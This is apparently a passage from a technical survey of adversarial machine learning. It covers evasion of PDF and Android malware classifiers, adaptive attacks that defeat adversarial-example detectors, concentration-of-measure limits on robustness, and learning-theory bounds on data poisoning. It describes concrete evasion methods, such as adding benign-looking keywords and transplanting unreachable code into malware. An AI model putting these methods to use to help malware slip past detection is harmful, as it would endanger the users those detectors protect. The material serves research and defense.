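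Biggio and colleagues call the extra term the mimicry component. It usually makes the attacker take a longer path and change the input more, but it can help them reach an input that the real classifier accepts.

Whether a malicious input must resemble benign ones depends on the shape of the classifier's boundary. If the boundary wraps tightly around known malicious examples, anything sufficiently unlike them will pass, including inputs that resemble nothing legitimate. If it wraps around the benign examples instead, the input must fall inside it. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this by altering a handwritten "3" until a classifier reads it as a "7", with a parameter λ that sets how strongly the attack favors similarity to known examples of the target class. With λ = 0, the classifier reliably accepted the altered digit as a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. With λ = 10, it looked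 like a mixture of the two digits.

### An experiment with PDF malware

The main experiment in the same paper used 500 malicious PDF files and 500 benign ones from the web. PDF files contain objects, and keywords such as /OpenAction describe them. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, but removing one is likely to corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add up to 50 keywords and remove none. They set each classifier to flag 0.5% of benign files.

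The first target was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each feature a fixed weight and separates the two classes by as wide a margin as possible. An attacker who knew the classifier could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF. The attack kept adding whichever keyword counted most strongly towards "benign", usually /Linearized. Such keywords occur mainly in legitimate PDFs, but malicious PDFs can contain them too.

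SVMs with a curved boundary were harder to evade than linear ones, and neural networks seemed harder still. But much of the networks' apparent strength came from a weakness in the attack. Far from the boundary, the network's score hardly changed, so gradient descent had no direction to follow. Adding the density term gave it one, and the attack succeeded much more often against the neural networks and one of the SVMs with a curved boundary. The term made the attack less successful against the linear SVM, where following the score alone already worked.

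In a second version of the test, the attacker had only 100 sample files, labeled them with the target classifier's outputs, and trained a substitute classifier to attack. Without the density term, these attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those of an attacker with full knowledge of the target.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because each random split left only about 250 benign files for testing, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% corresponds to one or two files. Averaging over five splits helps, but a test of this size cannot show what would happen at the much lower false-positive rates that a busy system might need. The finding that a few harmless additions were enough to pass as benign is easier to trust, because the classifier is linear and treats features anyone can add as evidence that a file is benign.

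Biggio and colleagues suggest designing classifiers that enclose the benign data more tightly, so that attackers have to imitate it. Imitation may sometimes be impossible, since a malicious PDF still has to contain a working exploit. However, they expect such classifiers to flag more legitimate files. A defender who can tolerate few false positives may therefore be able to tighten the boundary only slightly.

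### Keeping the program working

A list of keyword counts is easy to turn back into a PDF. With programs, an attacker may know which measurements would pass as benign but not how to build a program that has them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier works with, from the problem space, which contains the real objects.

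"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets out four constraints on attacks that modify real objects, such as programs, rather than their feature vectors. The attacker can use only the transformations available to them, such as adding code but not removing it. The modified object must preserve the relevant semantics, so malware must still do its harm. A person who inspects the object must find it plausible as a member of the distribution of real objects. The changes must also survive preprocessing, such as the deletion of unused code before the program reaches the classifier.

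Suppose a program z has features x, and the attacker wants to change them by δ. To satisfy the constraints, the attacker often has to change other features too. For example, adding a call to some function may require adding its parameters and the libraries it depends on. If T is the sequence of transformations and φ the function that computes features, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + s,

where s stands for these side effects. They can make the program look more benign or more malicious, and the attacker often cannot calculate them in advance.

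Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack, which modifies a real object such as a program, can exist only if some permitted change to the object's features would make the classifier mislabel it. The existence of such a change is enough if the attacker can modify the object to produce every permitted feature change exactly. This is roughly true of the pixels in a digital image but not of most software, so an attacker modifying software has to search for changes that work.

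The same paper presents an attack on Android malware detectors to test how much these constraints help the defender. The dataset had about 170,000 apps, roughly 10% of them malware. The main target was DREBIN, a linear SVM that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. Another target was Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

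The attack transplants code from benign apps into malware. First, it finds the 500 features that DREBIN or Sec-SVM associates most strongly with benign apps, and extracts up to five code fragments for each. It measures each fragment's side effects and adds the most useful fragments until the malware passes as benign. The new code sits behind conditions that are always false but hard for analysis tools to resolve, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. In early tests, the fragments added too many permissions, so the attack now allows each fragment at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

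Every app that the attack successfully produced evaded its target classifier, in most cases after less than 100 seconds of code modification. This result excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed and assumes an attacker who knows the classifier completely. Hardening the classifier also made it miss more unmodified malware. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (about 90%), while the hardened Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 (69%), so an attacker could have sent nearly a third of them past Sec-SVM unchanged.

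Pierazzi and colleagues then compared the altered malware with benign apps on general statistics of the code. The vast majority fell within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. They present this as a rough check. It examines each statistic separately, so an app could still have an unusual combination of ordinary values. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but the resulting apps were hardly more unusual, so the number of features changed is a poor measure of how conspicuous an attack is.

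*DroidBreaker* (2026) revisits the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues and finds that imitating benign apps by transplantation changes far more features than necessary. After a correction to the original code, the attack always succeeded, but it changed an average of 20.7 features against DREBIN and 26.6 against Sec-SVM. *DroidBreaker*'s own attack needed to change only 1.0 and 6.2, as few as an idealised attacker who edits the features directly. Transplantation can change hundreds of components and inject a lot of code to affect a single feature. So the need to keep an app working gives these detectors very little protection against a careful attacker.

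One response is to use a monotonic classifier, in which adding features can only raise the suspicion score, so additions like those in the PDF and Android attacks don't help the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues cite tests of this approach on Windows malware, in which it had many false positives and reduced the detection rate by 13% on average. Features typical of legitimate software also can't lower the score of a legitimate program that has a few suspicious ones.

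### Can a defender catch evasive inputs as outliers?

An input that fools a classifier may still be improbable under the benign distribution B in a way the classifier does not measure. Many researchers have hoped that a second detector could catch such inputs as outliers. They have mostly tested this idea on images, where the "benign" inputs are ordinary pictures and the attacker makes small changes to them that cause a wrong answer.

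*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Some attackers did not know a detector was present, while others knew exactly how it worked and optimised their images to fool both it and the classifier. The attackers who knew the detector defeated all ten. Five detectors made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data.

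One of the ten detectors directly tests the idea that evasive images are outliers. It estimates how densely the training images of a class fill the region around a new image, measured in the last hidden layer of the neural network, and rejects images from sparse regions. Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker the same kind of density estimate. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of evasive images had a higher estimated density than the originals, and so looked more typical by this measure, even though the attack had not tried to raise the density.

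The density detector did better on the handwritten digits. It caught attackers who did not know about it, and attackers who did know had to change the image almost twice as much to evade it, enough for people to begin to notice. An attacker with a separate 5% of the training data could still evade it with changes of the same size.

Even when evasive inputs lie outside B, the difference may be specific to the dataset. Another detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks that researchers had tried made them slightly positive. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the same measurement showed no difference between benign and evasive images.

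Several detectors also rejected too many ordinary images, even when the attacks weren't designed to evade them. One type had to reject 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of evasive ones. Another caught 81% of evasive images but rejected 28% of ordinary ones. At that rate, a system that receives a million ordinary inputs a day would raise 280,000 false alarms daily.

Newer detectors do better against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one classifier, including how stable its answer is when the image is flipped or cropped, and scales each signal using only ordinary images. It had the best average result in a comparison with 15 existing detectors. Gursoy and Mansard state that the attacks targeted only the classifier and did not adapt to the detector.

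Detection can fail completely when attacks do adapt. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary images. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught all the images in a heavily altered set. The attacker then changed the attack's objective to include a small penalty for this distance, and detection fell to zero while at least 99% of the attacks still worked. A related detector appeared to withstand the attack only because its threshold came from its training data. On new benign images, its false-positive rate was 77%.

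Training against attackers who know the detector gives more encouraging results. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, on images made to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of ordinary images. They then attacked the whole system on three image collections, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The verifier caught 39% to 47% of the images that had fooled the classifier. When the threshold was set to reject only 1% of ordinary images, it caught 22% to 29%.

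If a detector with these rates faced the million daily inputs from the start of this section, and all 100 attacks were of this kind, it would catch about 39 to 47 of them at the 5% setting and raise 50,000 false alarms. At the 1% setting, it would catch 22 to 29 and raise 10,000. A website that can ask a suspicious visitor to solve a puzzle might accept that many false alarms, but a team that investigates each one by hand could not.

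The verifier also did poorly when the limit applied to the total change across the image instead of to each pixel. At the 5% setting, it caught only 2.7% of evasive CIFAR-10 images, so it flagged them less often than it flagged ordinary photographs. This limit allowed the attacker larger changes, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps amounts to a total distance of about 1.7, and the limit was 3.0. On STL-10, another image collection, the verifier caught 62% of such evasive images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that protection against one type of change does not reliably extend to others.

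A second detector can hinder an attacker even when it fails to detect the attack, because having to satisfy it may leave the attacker less freedom to fool the classifier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines a detector that checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same under small disturbances. An attacker who optimised heavily for stability made the altered images look more stable than ordinary ones, so the detector did worse than guessing. But only 6% to 9% of those attacks, depending on the size of the permitted change, still altered the classifier's answer. The paper did not try stronger adaptive attacks and makes no claim of robustness, so a better attack might both evade the detector and fool the classifier.

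## Does the shape of the data decide how small an evasive change can be?

Most attempts to stop small changes from fooling image classifiers have failed, and some researchers suspect that the cause is the data more than the classifiers. In certain distributions with many features, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if such errors are rare, so a small change is enough to evade any classifier that makes errors. If natural data had this property, a fixed benign distribution B would limit how robust a classifier could be, however well the defender trained it.

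### Concentration of measure

Suppose each input has n features, and each feature independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions. Let E be the error set, which contains every input the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be its probability. Let E_r contain every input within distance r of E, using ordinary straight-line distance. An attacker who can move an input by up to r can cause an error on exactly the inputs in E_r. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, gives a minimum size for this set:

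P(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With r = 2.33, the right-hand side is Φ(0), or 50%, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. Whether 2.33 is a large change depends on the number of features, n, which does not appear in the formula. A typical input has length √n, which is 28 for n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. Two random inputs are then about 40 apart, so a change of 2.33 is small. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, the typical length is 55, so the same change is relatively smaller.

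For example, a classifier might err exactly when the first feature exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. The first feature of a typical input is near 0, so the attacker only has to raise it by about 2.33, without changing the other 783. By the inequality, no other set of errors with the same probability would be further from the rest of the inputs. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, meaning that any set with non-negligible probability lies close to almost every point.

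Making the classifier more accurate helps only slowly, as the table shows.

| Error rate μ | Half of inputs lie within | 99% of inputs lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

The last row has one ten-millionth as many errors as the first, but the distance in the middle column is only 2.6 times as large.

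### Two concentric spheres

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on artificial data. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. Points are equally likely to come from either sphere and are spread evenly over its surface. An error is a point that the classifier assigns to the wrong sphere. The attacker has to keep the altered input on its original sphere, so its true class never changes and it is still a possible draw from the data.

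The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. But when they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors an average of 0.18 away. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

They also proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

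Φ⁻¹(1−μ) / √n,

where μ is the error rate on the inner sphere. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10, and one in ten million allows about 0.23. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier. Networks of three different designs, trained on various amounts of data, all came close to the largest distance the theorem allows. For these data, then, the networks' vulnerability followed almost entirely from their error rates.

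The bound does not constrain a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly when trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, it still made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but its boundary was badly distorted in most directions and attacks succeeded. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that, after training on a modest amount of data, classifies the spheres almost perfectly with or without an attacker.

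### A theorem for any concentrated distribution

The sphere and the Gaussian are special cases. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved a similar result for any distribution and any measure of distance, as long as the two together are concentrated. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set holding at least half the probability. In a concentrated distribution, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

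The theorem states that if the error rate μ is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To prove this, suppose instead that at least half of all inputs are in the set S of inputs further than b from every error. By the definition of α, the inputs further than b from S have probability at most α(b). The errors have probability μ, which is greater than α(b), so at least one error must lie within b of S. This contradicts the definition of S. Once the attacker can reach errors from half of all inputs, slightly larger changes are enough to reach errors from almost all the others.

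Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody apply the theorem to normal Lévy families, which include the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube. If distances are scaled so that two random inputs are about 1 apart, the change an attacker needs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Distributions with independent features are also normal Lévy families when distance means the number of features changed. This case looks relevant to spam filters that record only which words occur. In such a distribution, the share of inputs within b changes of an error is at least

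1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ.

For a filter with 10,000 possible words and a 1% error rate, about 230 changes are enough to make the filter misclassify at least half of all messages. But many emails contain fewer than 230 different words, and the theorem assumes that words occur independently, which they don't in real messages. The simulated spammers described earlier needed only 30 to 50 changes, so those filters were much easier to evade than the theorem implies they must be.

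These theorems show that errors exist nearby, but not that an attacker can find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly addresses this with polynomial-time attacks, and cites earlier ones for inputs with independent features.

### What counts as an error?

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody count an altered input as an error only if the classifier's answer differs from the altered input's true class. Others compare the answer with the original input's true class, or with the classifier's answer to the original. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that the three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and small changes almost never alter the true class. But the choice of definition matters a great deal for theorems about perfect classifiers.

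Under the definition that compares the classifier's answers before and after a change, a classifier that is always right on unaltered inputs can still be vulnerable. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 and belong to ten equally common classes. A change of length 0.5 can alter such a classifier's answer for at least 94% of inputs. In 784 dimensions, this change is small compared with the distance between two random points in the cube, which is about 11.

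But a perfect classifier changes its answer only when the true class changes, so in this example nearly every input is a small step away from truly belonging to another class. That does not seem to be true of photographs. An attacker would also gain nothing from such a step, since malware that has become harmless no longer does its job. A better definition of evasion therefore requires the altered input itself to be misclassified, and under that definition the theorems do not apply to perfect classifiers.

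### Is natural data concentrated?

Researchers can only estimate from samples how concentrated natural images are. Gilmer and colleagues did this for MNIST by searching for a set that contained 1% of the digits and lay as far as possible from the others. They found one at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Errors can therefore lie much further from typical digits, so the shape of the data does not explain why such small changes cause this network to make errors.

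Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. For a given error rate, they search for the error set that grows least when enlarged by the attacker's permitted change. When the limit on that change applies to each pixel separately, they fit boxes around dense clusters of training images, treat everything outside the boxes as errors, and measure the result on test images. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together. With finite data, the search may miss a set that grows even less.

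The table compares the sets they found with the most robust trained classifiers they knew of in 2019. Each cell gives the error rates before and after the attack.

| Images and permitted change | Best error set found | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by 0.3 of its range | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, total distance of 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by 8 steps out of 255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

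On MNIST with a cap on the change to each pixel, the trained classifier was already close to the estimated limit. In the other two rows, attacks caused far more errors than concentration requires. The search may have missed better sets, which would make the gap wider. But the sets are hypothetical, and training a classifier whose errors fall in them may be difficult or impossible.

Later work refined both parts of the estimate. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches among sets with a flat boundary, like the one in the Gaussian example. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers only error sets with high enough label uncertainty. This should give a more realistic limit if real classifiers tend to err on ambiguous inputs.

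### When a robust classifier can exist

The cube example depends on each class being spread thinly over the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that makes this dependence explicit. Suppose the inputs of one class lie in the cube with density at most U, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or within distance r of a different answer, with probability at least

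1 − U e^(−πr²) / (2πr).

If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of inputs. If the class instead uses only 90% of each pixel's range, it occupies a tiny part of the 784-dimensional cube, and U is about 10³⁶. The formula then gives a negative number, and so no information, until r reaches about 5, roughly half the distance between two random inputs of that class.

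*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows what a data distribution needs for a robust classifier to exist. The paper counts an error when the classifier's answer differs from the true class of the original input. It calls a class "concentrated" if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, whose standard example is evenly spread data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the less confusing term "localized".

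Pal and colleagues prove that if a classifier is robust to changes of length r, at least one class must be localized. An input is safe from such changes only if it lies at least r inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, shrinking the radius of a 784-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about 0.04% of its volume. The safe inputs must therefore fit into a very small volume.

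A robust classifier exists if the classes are localized in regions that are also separated, so that few inputs of one class come within 2r of another class's region. The classifier can assign each region, plus a margin of r around it, to that region's class. Localization alone is not enough, because two classes might occupy the same small region. The proof does not provide a way to learn these regions from examples.

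Pal and colleagues argue that natural images probably are localized, because people recognise them well despite small changes. People sometimes misread a badly written 5 as a 6. If images were as concentrated as a Gaussian, such misread images should lie close to almost every digit, yet tiny changes to a digit do not seem to fool people. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has searched for people's nearest errors as precisely as attacks search for those of a neural network.

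### Changing the distribution but keeping the meaning

Ding and colleagues tested the data's influence directly by changing how images are distributed while keeping what they show. A simple case shows why the distribution could matter. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube and the class depends only on whether the first feature exceeds one half, an attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.1 can succeed only on the 20% of inputs closest to the boundary. The inputs can then be rearranged so that the class depends on whether the average of all 784 features exceeds one half. A perfect classifier still exists, but the average of so many features is nearly always close to one half, so the same attacker can now succeed on at least 97% of inputs.

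The experiments used MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, and CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. The researchers made the digits more like photographs by smoothing their edges, and made the photographs more like the digits by pushing each pixel towards the nearer end of its range. At one setting, a pixel value of 0.7 becomes about 0.9. People can still recognise the changed images. For each version, the researchers trained new classifiers and tested them on images changed in the same way, so the results do not reflect a mismatch between training and test data.

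Ordinary training gave similar accuracy on all the versions when there was no attack. After adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered to fool it, accuracy under attack differed greatly between versions. It also changed with the brightness correction applied to photographs, so the same training method might produce a less robust classifier for photographs taken in different light.

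The clearest comparison, by Ding and colleagues, used a method that can prove an upper limit on the share of test images an attacker could exploit. On ordinary MNIST, the limit was 37.70%. When they rounded every pixel to black or white before training and testing, it fell to 3.00%, and the classifier still labelled 97.65% of unaltered images correctly. This may be partly because, when every legitimate pixel is exactly 0 or 1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 0.5 by rounding. Rounding can't reliably undo changes to the grey pixels at the edge of an ordinary digit, because a small change can alter which way they round.

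Ding and colleagues looked for a general explanation in the distance between classes and in how much room the attacker has to alter an image, but did not find a definitive one. Their experiments still show that accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to robustness, even when the task and training method are the same. A defender should therefore retest robustness when the benign distribution drifts, even if accuracy has not changed.

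### Does higher resolution make evasion easier?

If concentration of measure caused the vulnerability of image classifiers, adding dimensions should make it worse. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by reducing high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, so that each version shows the same things with a different number of pixels. Enlarging images by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels would not test this properly, because it adds dimensions without adding detail.

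They found that as resolution rose, the classes became more localized, with each occupying a share of the whole space that shrank exponentially. This undermines the density assumption behind results such as Shafahi's. Evasion became easier, even though the localization on its own might suggest that robust classifiers become easier to build. The smallest distortion that achieved a given success rate fell with rising resolution, both for standard classifiers and for ones designed to be robust. Forcing a particular wrong answer required only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank.

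These findings are compatible with the theorems of Pal and colleagues, which require the classes to be separated as well as localized and do not guarantee that training will find a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the interaction between geometry and data or the design of neural networks. Other recent theory still depends on concentration. For example, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) describes concentration as an additional assumption about the data that an earlier proof about robust models needs.

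### What a fixed distribution implies for evasion

When the distribution is fixed and concentrated, the theorems limit how robust a classifier can be if its error rate is above some small level. Nearly all practical classifiers make errors, so the exemption for perfect ones rarely applies. When the classes are localized and well separated, there may be no useful limit. The measurements on photographs suggest that natural images are closer to this second case, at least for the small changes that researchers usually study, and that the classifiers tested so far are much less robust than the data would allow.

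For evasion, the relevant error rate is the false-negative rate, and the relevant distribution is the distribution of the attacker's starting inputs. The overall error rate can be misleading. If only 0.01% of traffic is malicious, a classifier that labels everything benign stops no attacks, even though its error rate is 0.01% and no change to an input can alter its output.

B still matters here because it affects how many malicious inputs the defender can catch within the false-positive budget. Suppose the features of malicious inputs follow the standard Gaussian, and the budget forces a detector to miss 10% of these inputs. Then at least half of all malicious inputs lie within a distance of 1.28 of one that gets through. If a less spread-out benign distribution let the defender catch 99% within the same budget, that distance would rise to 2.33. These distances are the best the defender could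 achieve, and the actual ones might be smaller.

Two features of real attacks weaken the connection. The theorems assume the attacker can move an input in any direction, but someone who can only add keywords to a PDF may be unable to reach the nearest error. They also assume a random starting input, so they matter little when the attacker can choose one that the classifier already misses.

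## How much error can poisoning force, and does it matter if benign examples can be removed?

A poisoning attack causes new mistakes instead of exploiting those the trained classifier already makes, as an evasion attack does. Learning theorists have worked out how many mistakes an attacker with a given poison fraction η can force on even the best learning method. That number depends on whether the attacker can only add false examples or can also remove true ones.

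Most of this work uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a model Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Inputs come from a distribution D, which for a filter is the whole traffic mixture (1−p)B + pM. An unknown target rule, which belongs to a known class of rules, gives every input its correct label, benign or malicious. Given labeled examples drawn from D, the learner must, with high probability, produce a classifier with a low error rate on new inputs from D. The attacker corrupts the training examples but not the later inputs, so the results apply only to poisoning.

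### Three models of corruption

Huber contamination, a model from statistics, gives the attacker the least power. The attacker chooses a distribution of false examples before any data arrive. Each training example then comes from that distribution with probability η, and is otherwise a correctly labeled draw from D.

In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, the attacker gets to replace each example in turn with probability η. The replacement can have any input and any label, and the attacker can base it on the earlier examples, but they can't choose which examples they get to replace.

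Nasty noise is the strongest of the three. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) lets the attacker see the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. Only the number of replacements is limited. It follows the same distribution as under malicious noise and averages a fraction η of the sample.

The models differ in which true examples survive. Under Huber contamination and malicious noise, the survivors are still a random sample from D, because the attacker does not choose which examples are replaced, as it can under nasty noise. Suppose 4% of a company's mail consists of invoices from one supplier. With η = 5%, a nasty-noise attacker can remove all of these invoices from the training set, while a malicious-noise attacker has to leave about 95% of them.

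Huber contamination and malicious noise are versions of the insertion model. They fit attacks by an outsider who sends messages to a filter that learns from the mail it receives. Nasty noise fits attacks by someone who can edit a stored training set. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) notes that nasty noise reduces to malicious noise if the attacker must handle examples one at a time.

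### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved a limit on what any learner can achieve under malicious noise. Their argument uses two possible rules and an attacker who makes the training data look the same whichever is true.

Here is a simplified version. Suppose the two rules agree on everything except one message, "Your invoice is attached", which makes up a share ε of D. Rule 1 labels it malicious and rule 2 labels it benign. The attacker spends all their poison on copies of this message with the wrong label. If rule 1 is true, a share (1−η)ε of the training data consists of copies labeled malicious, and a share η consists of copies labeled benign. If rule 2 is true, these two shares swap. They are equal when

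(1−η)ε = η, which means ε = η/(1−η).

The training data then give no information about which rule is true. A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label, so under one of the two rules it will be wrong every time the message arrives. Its error rate under that rule will be η/(1−η), which is 5.3% when η = 5%.

In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 950 would be clean, including 50 copies of the message with the right label. The 50 poisoned examples would be copies with the wrong label. More computing power does not help, and neither does collecting more data, because the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion.

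A learner can therefore guarantee an error rate of ε only if η is below ε/(1+ε). The closer η is to this limit, the more data the learner needs. If η is below the limit by Δ, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. Halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

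With enough data, the simple method of empirical risk minimisation comes close to the limit. It picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. In the set of 1,000, the true rule can disagree only with the 50 poisoned examples, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most 50. Even if all of those are clean, it is wrong on only 50 of the 950 clean examples, or 5.3%. The clean examples are a random sample from D, so with a large enough training set the error rate on new inputs will be about the same. Huber contamination has the same limit, because the attacker in the invoice example always adds the same false message and does not need to adapt.

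Accidental labeling errors do much less harm than the same number of errors made by an attacker, who can put them all in one place. If each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, many efficient learning methods can be modified to reach any desired accuracy. At a rate of 5%, only two or three of 50 copies of the invoice message would have a wrong label, so the correct label would be in the clear majority.

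### What removing examples adds

Now suppose the attacker can also remove examples, and the invoice message makes up 10% of D. A clean training set of 1,000 contains about 100 copies of the message, all correctly labeled. The attacker replaces 50 of them with mislabeled copies, leaving about 50 with each label. A deterministic classifier again has to pick one label, and if it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 10% of all inputs.

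In general, a nasty attacker can force an error rate of 2η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) traces this argument to Bshouty and colleagues, who also showed that empirical risk minimisation achieves about 2η. If the attacker replaces 50 of 1,000 examples (η = 5%), the chosen rule disagrees with at most 50 examples in the corrupted set. Restoring the 50 originals can add at most 50 more disagreements, for a total of 100, or 2η of the examples.

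This attack produces the same training set as the malicious-noise attack, with 900 ordinary examples and 100 copies of the invoice message, 50 with each label, but the clean data behind it are different. If the attacker could only add examples, the message must have made up about 5.3% of all traffic. If they could also remove examples, it may have made up 10%. Removing examples lets the attacker hide how common the message is.

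Removal matters even more under the class limit, if that limit means the attacker cannot put a benign label on a false example. An attacker who can only add examples then cannot carry out the invoice attack. They can still add copies of the message labeled malicious, but a defender who knows that benign labels are genuine needs only one benign-labeled copy to conclude that the message is legitimate. If the message is legitimate and makes up 5% of D, an attacker who can also remove examples can replace all 50 copies in the training set with copies labeled malicious. The data then look exactly as they would if the message were malicious, and a classifier that fits them will wrongly flag 5% of all inputs.

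### How much depends on one common input?

Both limits rely on a single input that makes up 5% or 10% of all traffic. Blanc considers this unsatisfactory, since a practical system could memorise the right label for an input that common. Without such an input, the attacker has to make the two rules disagree on a region containing many different inputs. The classifier can then hedge, for example by blocking half of the disputed messages, so that it is wrong on only about half of the region whichever rule is true.

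A randomised classifier may answer differently each time it receives the same input, so it can split its answers between labels even on a single common message. Blanc worked out the best error rates for such classifiers and showed that deterministic ones can nearly match them when no single input is common. The table gives the limits for η = 5%.

| Attack | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
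|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1−η) = 5.3% | half of η/(1−η) = 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, D unknown to the learner | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, D known to the learner | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |

The difference between 7.5% and 5% comes from removing examples. Suppose a clean training set of 1,000 has 50 copies of the invoice message, 50 copies of a newsletter, and 900 other messages that each occur about once. The attacker replaces almost all the newsletters with mislabeled copies of the invoice message. They leave one newsletter, also mislabeled, so that it looks like any other rare message. The classifier can do no better than chance on the invoice message, which adds 2.5% to its error. It also can't detect that the newsletter's label is wrong, so it misclassifies newsletters, which adds another 5%.

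A learner given a complete description of D would detect that a message which should make up 5% of the data had nearly disappeared. Blanc shows that a large enough sample of unlabeled inputs is enough to do this, as long as the attacker has not tampered with the sample. Nobody has yet found a way to run this method efficiently.

### Learning from benign examples alone

The limits above assume that the learner has examples of both classes. Some intrusion detectors learn only from traffic assumed to be normal, and Kearns and Li proved that learning from a single class can tolerate far less poison.

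Suppose there are 21 unusual kinds of network request. Twenty are legitimate and one is an attack, but the defender does not know which one. Each legitimate kind makes up 0.5% of benign traffic, so together they make up 10%. The attacker adds the malicious kind to the training data until it is as common as each of the others, which takes a poison fraction of about 0.5%. Nothing in the detector's training data then distinguishes the malicious kind from the legitimate ones.

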